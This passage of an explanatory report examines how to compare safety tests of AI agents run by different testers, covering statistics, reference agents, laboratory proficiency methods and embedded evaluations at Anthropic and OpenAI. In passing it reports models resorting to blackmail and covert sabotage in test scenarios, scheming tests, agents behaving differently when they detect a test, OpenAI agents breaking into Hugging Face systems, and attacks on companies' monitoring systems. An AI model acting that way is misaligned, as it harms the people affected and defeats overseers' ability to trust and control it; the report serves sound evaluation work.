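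Better statistical software doesn't solve this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the variation in benchmark scores among its sources, such as the difficulty of individual questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar framework for results with several layers, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. Both approaches can give one tester's results a more realistic margin of error. But if an analyst fitted such a model to the hospital's two reports, the analyst's assumptions would entirely determine how much of the difference between them was attributed to the agents and how much to the testers.

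### How far apart two testers can put equal agents

The hospital can still ask how large tester effects usually are. If several testers have examined the same system, and their results have a standard deviation of s, then two testers' results on equally good systems should differ by less than this amount about 95% of the time:

tolerance = 1.96 × √2 × s

The formula includes √2 because both testers contribute to the difference. The pilot in which three government institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B provides figures for trying the formula.

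| Question set | Scores | Standard deviation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5, 73.3, 82.7 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| GSM8K, before joint debugging | 89.9, 94.8, 96.4 | 3.4 points | 9 points |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2, 94.8, 96.4 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

On SQuAD2.0, two equally good models could score 13 points apart just because different institutes had tested them. The margins of error in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report, 0.4 points for the UK's score and 0.3 for the US score, do not include this difference. They cover only how precisely each institute measured the model with its own prompt. A reader who relied on them would have taken a 2-point gap between two models as a real difference. On GSM8K, sharing code and logs cut the tolerance needed for differences between testers by about three quarters.

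Three testers are far too few to estimate the spread well. If testers' results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the SQuAD2.0 standard deviation runs from 2.5 to 30 points, so the tolerance could be from 7 to 82 points. With 30 testers and the same standard deviation, the tolerance would be between 10 and 18 points. The institutes also chose different SQuAD2.0 prompts on purpose, which testers trying to agree would not do.

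The bigger problem is that these were question-answering tests. A 13-point tolerance is unsuitable for comparing attack success rates of 5% and 2%. Tester effects may well be larger for agents, since testers have more choices to make. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

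For agents, the same formula gives a rough tolerance of about 19 points, based on six pairs of results from the test that the Singapore and Korean institutes built separately. One pair, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, accounts for more than 90% of the variance behind that figure. A good part of the 19 points is also due to chance, because there were few runs.

Another weakness of the formula for the hospital is that it treats the two testers as a random draw from all testers, whereas vendors choose theirs. Suppose a vendor knew the habits of three testers and hired the one most favourable to its agent. On average, the agent's score would be about 0.85 standard deviations better than with a randomly chosen tester, or 4 points with the SQuAD2.0 spread. A tolerance allows for differences in either direction, so it doesn't correct for vendors choosing favourable testers.

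### Five ways to link the testers

To do better than a tolerance, somebody has to collect results that link the two testers. The options below start with the cheapest.

| Option | Extra work | What the hospital learns | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full protocol | Some staff time | Which methods differed | How much the differences mattered |
| Have every tester run a reference agent | One more agent per tester, whose result serves all of its clients | The gap between the testers on that agent | Whether the gap is the same on the vendors' agents |
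| Have a second tester repeat a sample | A new contract, access to the product and part of a test | Whether another tester agrees about the vendor's own agent | Whether the two would agree outside the sample |
| Rotate the testers | New preparation each round, and a wait for the next round | The difference between agents, with steady tester effects cancelled out | What changed between the rounds |
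| Have all testers test all agents | Four full tests instead of two for two vendors, or 36 instead of six for six vendors with a tester each | The vendor, tester and interaction effects separately | Whether every tester missed the same flaw |

Publishing a protocol helps most if the testers write it before they start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggests registering a test's design in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Otherwise, a tester could try several set-ups and describe only the one it ended up using. But two teams could follow the same protocol exactly and still differ in how inventive their attackers are.

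### Correcting results with a reference agent

A reference agent is one that several testers all test, so that their other results can be put on one scale. Suppose the hospital asks both testers to attack the same third agent, with these results:

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | Not tested |
| Agent B | Not tested | 2% |
| Reference agent | 9% | 4% |

Against the same reference agent, tester A's attack success rate was 5 points higher than tester B's. To remove that gap, the hospital subtracts each tester's result for the reference agent from its result for the vendor's agent. Agent A scores 5 − 9 = −4 and agent B scores 2 − 4 = −2. Agent A now looks 2 points safer than agent B, although its original attack success rate was 3 points higher.

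The correction adds noise because it uses four measured rates instead of two. If each tester made 200 attacks on the reference agent, the 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from about 9 points in agent A's favour to 5 points in agent B's. To rule out a tie, each tester would need to make about 2,000 attacks on each of its two agents, or 8,000 in total. That is feasible with automated attacks but not with attacks written by hand.

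Interactions can make the correction wrong however many attacks there are. Suppose tester A's 5-point advantage on the reference agent comes from a trick with email attachments, and neither vendor's agent can open attachments. The trick doesn't work on either agent, so tester B would also have found 5% on agent A, and tester A would also have found 2% on agent B. Agent B really is 3 points safer, and the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. The hospital couldn't tell from the table that this had happened, because the numbers would be the same either way.

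The Singapore–Korea results show that correcting scores with a reference agent can make a comparison of real agents much less accurate. On Singapore's scenarios, Singapore's institute found that Model A completed 16.7% of runs correctly and safely, and Korea's found 26.7% for Model C. Suppose these were the only results for the two models, and that Model B was the reference agent, with 58.3% in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea. Model A would be 41.6 points below the reference and Model C 8.3 points below it, so the corrected results would put Model A 33 points behind Model C. But each institute actually tested both models, and the gap was 7 points in Singapore and 12 in Korea, much closer to the uncorrected gap of 10 points.

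A scheme should therefore use several reference agents and check that the gap between testers is similar for all of them. In this example, Singapore's results are about 2 points higher than Korea's for Model A, 23 points higher for Model B, and 3 points lower for Model C. These gaps vary too much for a single correction. Reference agents should also have the same kinds of tools and permissions as the products under test, so that a technique specific to one tester works on all of them or none.

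The comparison also depends on whether the correction uses percentage points or odds. Subtracting percentage points assumes that tester A adds 5 points on every agent, which implies that tester B would have found a rate of 0% on agent A. An analyst could instead assume that tester A multiplies the odds of success. On the reference agent, tester A's odds are 2.4 times tester B's (9 to 91, against 4 to 96). Dividing tester A's odds on agent A by 2.4 gives a rate of 2.2%, almost equal to the 2% that tester B found for agent B. Odds usually work better than points for rates near 0% or 100%. Results on both a weak and a strong reference agent would help to show which assumption fits these testers.

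### Repeating, rotating and sharing the tests

With only two vendors, a repeated sample is a better choice because it tests the agents the hospital might buy. Tester B would attack agent A, and ideally tester A would also attack agent B. There are two ways to do this, and each measures something different.

The second tester can rerun the first tester's attacks to see whether a different set-up and scorer produce the same outcomes. This takes relatively few runs, because the results are compared attack by attack. If both testers run the same 100 attacks, and 8 succeed only for tester A and 1 only for tester B, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

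Alternatively, the second tester can write its own attacks, with the same hours and budget as the first. This costs more, but it is the only way to find out whether tester A's staff are better at breaking agents. The hospital should insist on some of these attacks, because the main doubt about its two reports is how hard each tester tried.

Rotation spreads the cost over time. In the first year, tester A examines agent A and tester B examines agent B, and in the second year they swap. The hospital then averages the two yearly differences between the agents. Tester A's habits raise agent A's rate in one year and agent B's in the other, so their effects cancel out if the habits stay the same. But by the second year, both vendors will probably have released new versions and the testers will have learned new attacks, so the average might describe products that are no longer on sale. Rotation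 is better suited to a regulator that follows vendors for years, and it stops a tester from becoming too comfortable with one client.

Having every tester test every agent gives the most complete answer. With enough runs in each pairing to estimate the noise, an analyst can separate all the terms in the equation. But the cost grows quickly, and each vendor has to give several outside teams access to its product. Full coverage probably makes sense only for an occasional study. Such a study could show whether interactions are small enough for a scheme to rely on reference agents the rest of the time.

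### How other laboratories check one another

Laboratories that measure the sulphur in fuel or the lead in water have the same problem, and they have standard ways of dealing with it. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines two extremes of variation:

- Repeatability describes how closely results agree when the same operator measures identical items in the same laboratory, with the same method and equipment, within a short time.
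- Reproducibility describes how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method on identical items, with different operators and equipment.

Each has a limit, the difference that two results should stay within 95% of the time. To estimate these limits, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories. In the basic design, described by ISO (2025) in another part of the standard, each laboratory measures its sample several times. The variation within laboratories gives the repeatability standard deviation, s_r. The variation between them, after removing the part that is due to s_r, gives s_L. Then:

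reproducibility limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(s_L² + s_r²)

If s_r is 1 point and s_L is 3 points, one laboratory's repeated results should stay within 2.8 points of each other, while two laboratories' results could differ by up to 8.8. The tolerances calculated from the pilot are rough reproducibility limits. The 2.4-point figure for GSM8K is closer to the standard's definition than the 13 points for SQuAD2.0, because reproducibility assumes that everyone follows the same written method. ISO warns that the 95% figure may be quite inaccurate when fewer than 30 laboratories take part. It also treats large differences between laboratories as a sign that the written method may need more detail, which is what the GSM8K bug showed.

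Proficiency testing uses similar exercises to grade the laboratories themselves. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), the final draft of a standard for the organisations that run these exercises, describes several ways to score a participant. One of the most common is the z-score:

z = (participant's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the assessment

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer. The organiser sets the standard deviation to reflect how much variation it considers acceptable, and may base it on expert judgement or earlier rounds. Suppose a reference agent has an assigned attack success rate of 12%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A tester that reports 20% gets a z-score of (20 − 12)/3 = 2.7, and one that reports 9% gets −1. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one above 3 or below −3 requires action, and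 anything in between is a warning.

These scores mean little if the tests are small. A tester that made only 50 attacks would fall outside the acceptable range about one time in eight by chance, even if its true rate was exactly 12%. The assigned value may also be uncertain. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories in such schemes, recommends replacing the score's denominator with √(σ² + u²) when the uncertainty in the assigned value, u, is more than 0.3 times the standard deviation, σ. If the 12% were uncertain by 3 percentage points, the first tester's score would fall from a worrying 2.7 to an acceptable 1.9.

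ISO/IEC also discourages averaging a participant's scores over several items, because the average can hide a poor result on one of them. A tester that is good at email attacks and bad at browser attacks should get a separate score for each.

### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

Laboratory methods assume that, in ISO's words, "exactly the same thing is being measured, in exactly the same way". A vendor can update an agent overnight, so a reference agent needs a fixed copy of everything, including the model. In practice, this suggests using a model that anyone can download and store. Once every tester can break the reference agent on almost every attempt, they all report success rates near 100%, and the results no longer show how the testers differ. The organiser then has to introduce a new reference agent and have testers run both the old and new ones for a while, so that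 results from before and after the change can be compared.

Secrecy is also harder to maintain. Proficiency schemes must guard against collusion and falsified results. A chemist who learns another laboratory's answer gains only a number, but a tester that learns how someone else broke the reference agent can reproduce the attack and report a success rate that doesn't reflect its own skill. The organiser could give each tester a slightly different agent, but then they would no longer be testing the same one. Testers may also work harder on an agent they know will be used to judge them. ISO suggests disguising samples so that an operator doesn't know which ones are the same, and an organiser could similarly present the reference agent as an ordinary client's product.

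Chemistry and security testing differ most in what counts as an error. In chemistry, a reading far above the assigned value is as bad as one far below it. In security testing, the tester with the highest attack success rate may be the only one that did the job properly, because failed attacks are weak evidence that a system is secure. If the organiser treated the average of all testers' results as the right answer, a team that discovered a new kind of attack would get a bad score for it.

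One way round this is to build a reference agent with known weaknesses. ISO/IEC allows an organiser to assign a value based on how it made the item, as when a chemist adds a measured amount of lead to clean water. The organiser could plant 20 flaws in an agent and count how many each tester finds, with credit for any unplanned flaws they also find. However, the planted flaws would have to resemble those in real products, and somebody would have to keep inventing new ones.

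Testers also learn as they attack, so they may do better on the second agent they examine than on the first. A scheme can even this out by varying the order of agents between testers. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test is a harder problem. Laboratory samples such as water can't do this, so laboratory statistics offer no correction for it.

Finally, there may not be enough testers. ISO/IEC acknowledges that new fields often lack the proven methods, suitable test items and number of participants needed for proper proficiency testing. It suggests ungraded trial rounds and a "split-sample" design, in which as few as two laboratories test parts of the same material. This design suits the hospital's situation and is essentially the repeated sample described earlier. If one laboratory has demonstrably better methods, its result can serve as the assigned value for the other.

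### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their in-house safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Both sets of tests covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external filters, and the results apply to the models rather than to products such as ChatGPT.

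In principle, this exercise is the most expensive option in the table above, in which every tester tests every vendor's models. The general tester effect cancels out within each company's results, so the exercise links the vendors. But the two companies ran different tests, so nobody can estimate how far apart they would have scored the same model on the same test, which leaves the testers unlinked.

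Anthropic mainly used an auditing agent built on Claude. Starting from 250 prompts, the agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 longer ones. A Claude judge then scored the conversations, almost always with no indication of which model it was judging. Anthropic also tested for blackmail and sabotage in fictional workplaces. OpenAI tested whether models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted and resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and whether they invented facts or schemed. It tested for scheming by running each model 100 times in each of 13 environments.

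The companies' methods interacted with the models they tested, and not always in favour of the company running the test.

| Test feature | Run by | Models it probably made look worse |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only harness designed for Claude | Anthropic | OpenAI's. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts |
| A harness that discarded hidden reasoning between turns | Anthropic | Reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini |
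| Blackmail scenarios written with Claude's known faults in mind | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Conflicting instructions that people had found by attacking OpenAI's models | OpenAI | OpenAI's |
| An automatic grader that misread subtle refusals | OpenAI | All of them, but Claude more often |

The testers also used different model settings. Anthropic's auditing agent tested Claude with extended reasoning off, while OpenAI left it on in most of its tests. This could affect the comparison, because Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it on OpenAI's scheming tests.

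Some findings hold up across testers with different methods. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than o3 or Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI reported a related weakness in the same two models, even though they are its own products. It found them easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models from either company.

The evidence on which vendor's best models were safer is much weaker. Anthropic got a different ranking when it used a different auditing agent. With the first agent, o3 did as well as or better than the Claude models on most measures. With the second, which held many short conversations and made 50 investigations of each model, o3 showed no advantage. On OpenAI's test of attempts to bypass safeguards, o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, but after reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff attributed most of that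 gap to grading errors. On the scheming tests, they found almost no difference between the two vendors.

Both companies advised against using the results as a ranking. Anthropic ran o3 and o4-mini on a modified version of its blackmail test, where o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues say these figures are not directly comparable with the other models'. They also say Claude succeeded more often at covert sabotage mostly because the OpenAI models had difficulty with the harness. OpenAI says it was not attempting "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them.

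The two companies may repeat the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they were close to an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the agreement would be legally binding, cover commercially available models and prohibit each company from keeping the other's data after testing. The testing would be meant to find hidden weaknesses, which doesn't require comparable results. But the companies could compare the models with little extra work if both ran the same tasks on all of them, with the same harness and scoring rules. For the testers to rescore each other's runs later, someone would also have to keep the transcripts, and under the reported terms that would probably have to be the company whose model produced them.

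## Using a small set of trusted testers

Another way to compare rival vendors is to have a few outside organisations test all of them. These testers can use the same tasks, harness and scoring rules for every vendor. Vendors may also reveal more to a few familiar testers than they would to dozens. The testers gain experience that carries over between vendors, since an attack that breaks one vendor's agent is worth trying on the next.

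The testers' client lists can also overlap, which allows their results to be compared on the same agents without a separate study. Suppose three testers cover six vendors with one agent each, and two testers examine each agent. That takes 12 tests, and if the work is divided evenly, every pair of testers has two agents in common. If each vendor had hired a different tester, there would be 15 pairs of testers and no shared agents.

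Confidentiality rules limit how much these testers can use what they learn from one client when testing another. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the METR team inside Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. A technique the team discovers there may never reach the METR staff who examine OpenAI's models.

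### When a shared tester's bias cancels out

Suppose the hospital pays one tester to attack both agents, and the tester reports attack success rates of 9% for agent A and 6% for agent B. Because every tester misses some attacks, different true rates could produce this report. The table shows three such sets of true rates, ignoring chance.

| What the tester missed | True rate, agent A | True rate, agent B | Is the ranking right? | Should either agent pass a 10% threshold? |
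|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points on each agent | 14% | 11% | Yes, and so is the 3-point gap | No |
| Half of the successful attacks on each agent | 18% | 12% | Yes, but the real gap is 6 points | No |
| 2 points on agent A and 9 on agent B | 11% | 15% | No | No |

The bias cancels out of the gap only in the first row, where it is the same for both agents. In the third row, a strong vendor–tester interaction reverses the ranking.

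Both agents pass the 10% threshold in every row, and both should fail. A threshold involves only one agent's result, so there is no second result to cancel the tester's bias. Instead of using a fixed threshold, the hospital could have the same tester attack the agent it already uses, and require any new agent to do at least as well. The bias then cancels to the same extent as in a ranking, although the hospital still has to decide whether its current agent is safe enough.

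### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that such evaluators can examine things that a tester who has only the finished model can't, such as how a company monitors the agents its own staff use.

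The table compares the agreements that followed. METR's terms at Anthropic come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally.

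| Tester and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The general OpenAI terms below |
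| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
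| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which the announcement does not define | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four testers can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will tell the public which access requests OpenAI approved or declined.

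Critics think OpenAI has given much less than it promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though the White House accord asked outside assessors to do something close to that.

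Anthropic also gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR's team is in the third. A buyer who reads that a tester "works with Anthropic" would need to ask which tier it is in.

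### One tester inside both companies

METR is the only organisation embedded at both companies, but its access differs too much between them for a fair comparison. At Anthropic it can look into risks and practices across the company, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. If METR found ten problems at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, the most likely explanation would be that it had looked in more places at Anthropic. Unequal access therefore biases a comparison against the more open company, even with the same tester.

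METR's terms also differed between two reviews for the same company. It reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published the reviews 16 days apart. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. The second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), also drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on that information. A reader who sees METR's name on both reviews could easily assume that the evidence behind them was equally strong.

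METR's most comparable tests of two companies are of the systems that each uses to monitor its own agents. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. But Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the testers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers therefore cannot tell which system was better.

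The companies could make these assessments easier to compare by agreeing on terms in advance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, a narrow right to redact, and the same access as employees who do similar work. They suggest contract templates to save time, and using the same template at both companies would also make the results more comparable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. One claim Apollo is checking at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine oversight during internal use. If Anthropic let Apollo check the same claim with similar records, a regulator could compare the two findings without seeing either company's secrets.

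### Government testers

The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI also test systems from multiple vendors. They don't need fees from the companies they test, and they can draw on government expertise in national security. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both.

The institutes have had deep access without agreeing to compare vendors. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how UK AISI received internal policies and modified models with some protections removed, so that it could test safeguards against biological misuse. It could also use monitoring models that revealed their intermediate reasoning. UK AISI met weekly with OpenAI's team and submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its policies, engineering and training. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also found flaws, which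 OpenAI fixed within one business day. This is a good way to make a product safer, but it does not produce a score that can be compared with a competitor's, because the product keeps changing during testing.

Governments can also run comparisons without a vendor's cooperation if the model is public. In 2025, CAISI tested downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside American ones. A government has an interest in how domestic products compare with foreign ones, so buyers abroad might want a second institute to repeat part of the work. A more basic weakness of voluntary agreements is that a vendor expecting a poor result can decline to take part.

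### Why companies may prefer assessments that are hard to compare

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between producing facts and analysing evidence. A tester who attacks an agent and records how often it fails produces a fact. An analyst judges what all the facts together imply about risk, and the company usually supplies most of those facts. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need such different skills that one organisation may have little reason to do both.

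The distinction matters when the same tester works with two vendors. SecureBio, for example, produced facts by testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it analysed evidence when it reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Comparing the two pieces of work therefore can't show which company's model is safer.

Shlegeris also argues that making companies easy to compare can discourage them from sharing secrets with assessors. Even if an assessor publishes only a conclusion based on those secrets, sharing them is riskier for a company when readers can use the conclusion to rank it against its competitors. He concludes that comparison is useful for putting pressure on companies, but probably harmful when the aim is to learn the overall level of risk from confidential information.

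METR designed its largest cross-company exercise so far this way. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. According to Shlegeris, METR left some findings unattributed and deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. The four competitors might not have taken part if METR had planned to publish a ranking.

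Buyers and regulators can reply that this leaves them unable to act. A regulator who learns that one of four companies has weak monitoring doesn't know which one to investigate, and the company with the best monitoring gets no credit for it. The public also has to trust the assessor's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of such risks is too young to rely on such trust, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements.

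Anthropic's recent dealings with METR show the conflict is real. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Regulators would want those details to compare Anthropic's pace with OpenAI's.

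Shlegeris's classification of 13 projects and proposals suggests that comparison is more practical when the work doesn't rely on company secrets. He rates seven as not relying on secrets, and five of those as easy to compare, including tests of dangerous abilities and attacks on safeguards. The other six rely on secrets at least slightly. The four of these already carried out are all rated hard to compare, and the two with better ratings are still proposals. He also says evidence analysis suits comparison better than fact-finding does, but his ratings give little support for that and differ more clearly by use of secrets.

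The hospital is on the favourable side of that divide because it wants to know how well two finished products withstand attack. A tester can learn that with ordinary customer accounts, a mock mailbox and the vendors' permission to attack. Combining this comparison with an embedded assessment would make both harder, so a trusted tester should publish the product comparison and examine each company separately and confidentially.

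Unequal cooperation can still affect the public part. If a vendor withholds information, the tester can assume the worst or make its best guess. Shlegeris points out that guessing rewards companies for hiding poor results, while assuming the worst damages the assessor's credibility. The website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little, which made the rating less credible to some Google DeepMind staff. The tester could avoid both problems by leaving the score blank and stating what it asked for and what the vendor refused. The hospital could then decide how much the refusal matters.

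### Standard measurements across vendors

METR's time-horizon series is a working example of one tester measuring rival vendors' models. In 2025, METR estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI included the same measurement in the outside testing of GPT-5. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

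P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The curve puts models on one scale, even if the strongest solves nearly all the short tasks and the weakest solves almost none of the long ones.

The ranking of models can still depend on the reliability a buyer needs. Suppose agent A has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, while agent B has a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.5. Agent B ranks higher at 50% reliability, but at 80% reliability agent A can handle tasks of about 3 hours and agent B only about 1.5 hours. A hospital that wanted a dependable assistant should use the comparison at 80%.

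The series avoids the effect of using separate testers, but its estimates for the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, are imprecise. METR's rule on cheating also lowers some models' estimates more than others', so its effect does not cancel out when models are compared. A time horizon measures a model's capability rather than its safety, so a buyer needs a similar series for attacks on agents, with new attacks added regularly and older agents retested to keep the scale consistent.

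A 2026 proposal would extend this approach to all the benchmark results that developers publish when they release a model. Developers often run the same benchmark in different ways. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, but Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them, and OpenAI tested o3-mini and later models on 477. Anthropic averaged its results over 25 trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 5 for Opus 4.7.

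Under the proposal, developers would give an independent body access to a near-final model at least a week before release. The body would test the model in a standard set-up and, if the developer wanted, in a second set-up with the developer's own tools. It would report both results on the day of release. One organisation could do all the work, or specialists could divide it by subject. The testers would preferably be nonprofits with several funders, and no developer would have a seat on their boards.

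The plan suits automated tests better than attacks. A week is enough to run thousands of coding tasks, but it is much shorter than the EU code's 20 business days. The plan also covers only models. For agents, the independent body could run the common core of tests before release and the slower, product-specific attacks afterwards.

Developers may see little reason to join, since each can now choose a test set-up that makes its own agent look good. The proposal relies partly on competition, because once one company submits to independent testing, rivals that refuse will stand out. Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997, provides some support for this. Carmakers first complained that its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. Large customers could add pressure by refusing to buy models that have not been independently tested.

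### What happened with security software

MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has tested competing security products since 2018 in a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations. Its team re-enacts a known hacking group's methods step by step against each vendor's product, then publishes what each product detected. Every vendor in a round gets the same tester and scenario, which removes most of the mismatches the hospital has to deal with.

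MITRE doesn't score or rank products overall. Buyers differ in what they need, and a product that raises an alarm at every step may overwhelm a small security team. But vendors produce their own rankings, each using the measure on which its product did best. A scheme for agents could reduce this by publishing results weighted for the needs of a few typical buyers, such as a hospital or a bank, with weights that the organisers set before testing begins.

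Participation in MITRE's evaluations is voluntary, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in the 2025 round. However good MITRE's method was, buyers could not compare those three companies' current products with the rest. A withdrawal isn't evidence of a weak product, because taking part requires money and engineers' time. Major customers or regulators will probably have to require participation if a few trusted testers are to produce lasting comparisons of AI agents.

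MITRE's tests are also easier to standardise than attacks on agents. They check whether products detect methods a known group has already used, so MITRE can run the same sequence against every product. A fixed sequence of attacks on an agent would soon become the kind of reused test that CAISI found misleading.

### The risks of depending on a few testers

Existing testers are already stretched. When METR and Redwood staff investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said this analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

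Product tests need fewer people than this might suggest. If a team of three spends 20 business days on each agent, it can test about 12 agents a year. At that rate, seven or eight people could test all 30 agents in the AI Agent Index once a year, and about 30 people could test them every quarter. A few organisations could do that, but they couldn't also test the thousands of agents that smaller companies sell. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Much of this new capacity will therefore depend on a company whose models need testing.

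Even testers that refuse payment depend on vendors for access. METR is funded by donations, but it uses free computing credits from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends. According to Zvi, OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A tester that offends a vendor could lose access to that vendor's next model. Shlegeris says Redwood could survive being shut out because it relies little on official relationships, but that is harder for an organisation that works mainly inside the companies.

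Working with several vendors gives a tester some protection against being dropped by one of them. If customers expect every major agent to have a result from the same tester, a vendor that drops that tester has to explain the missing result. This works only if the tester publishes a list of the vendors it invited, including those that refused or withdrew.

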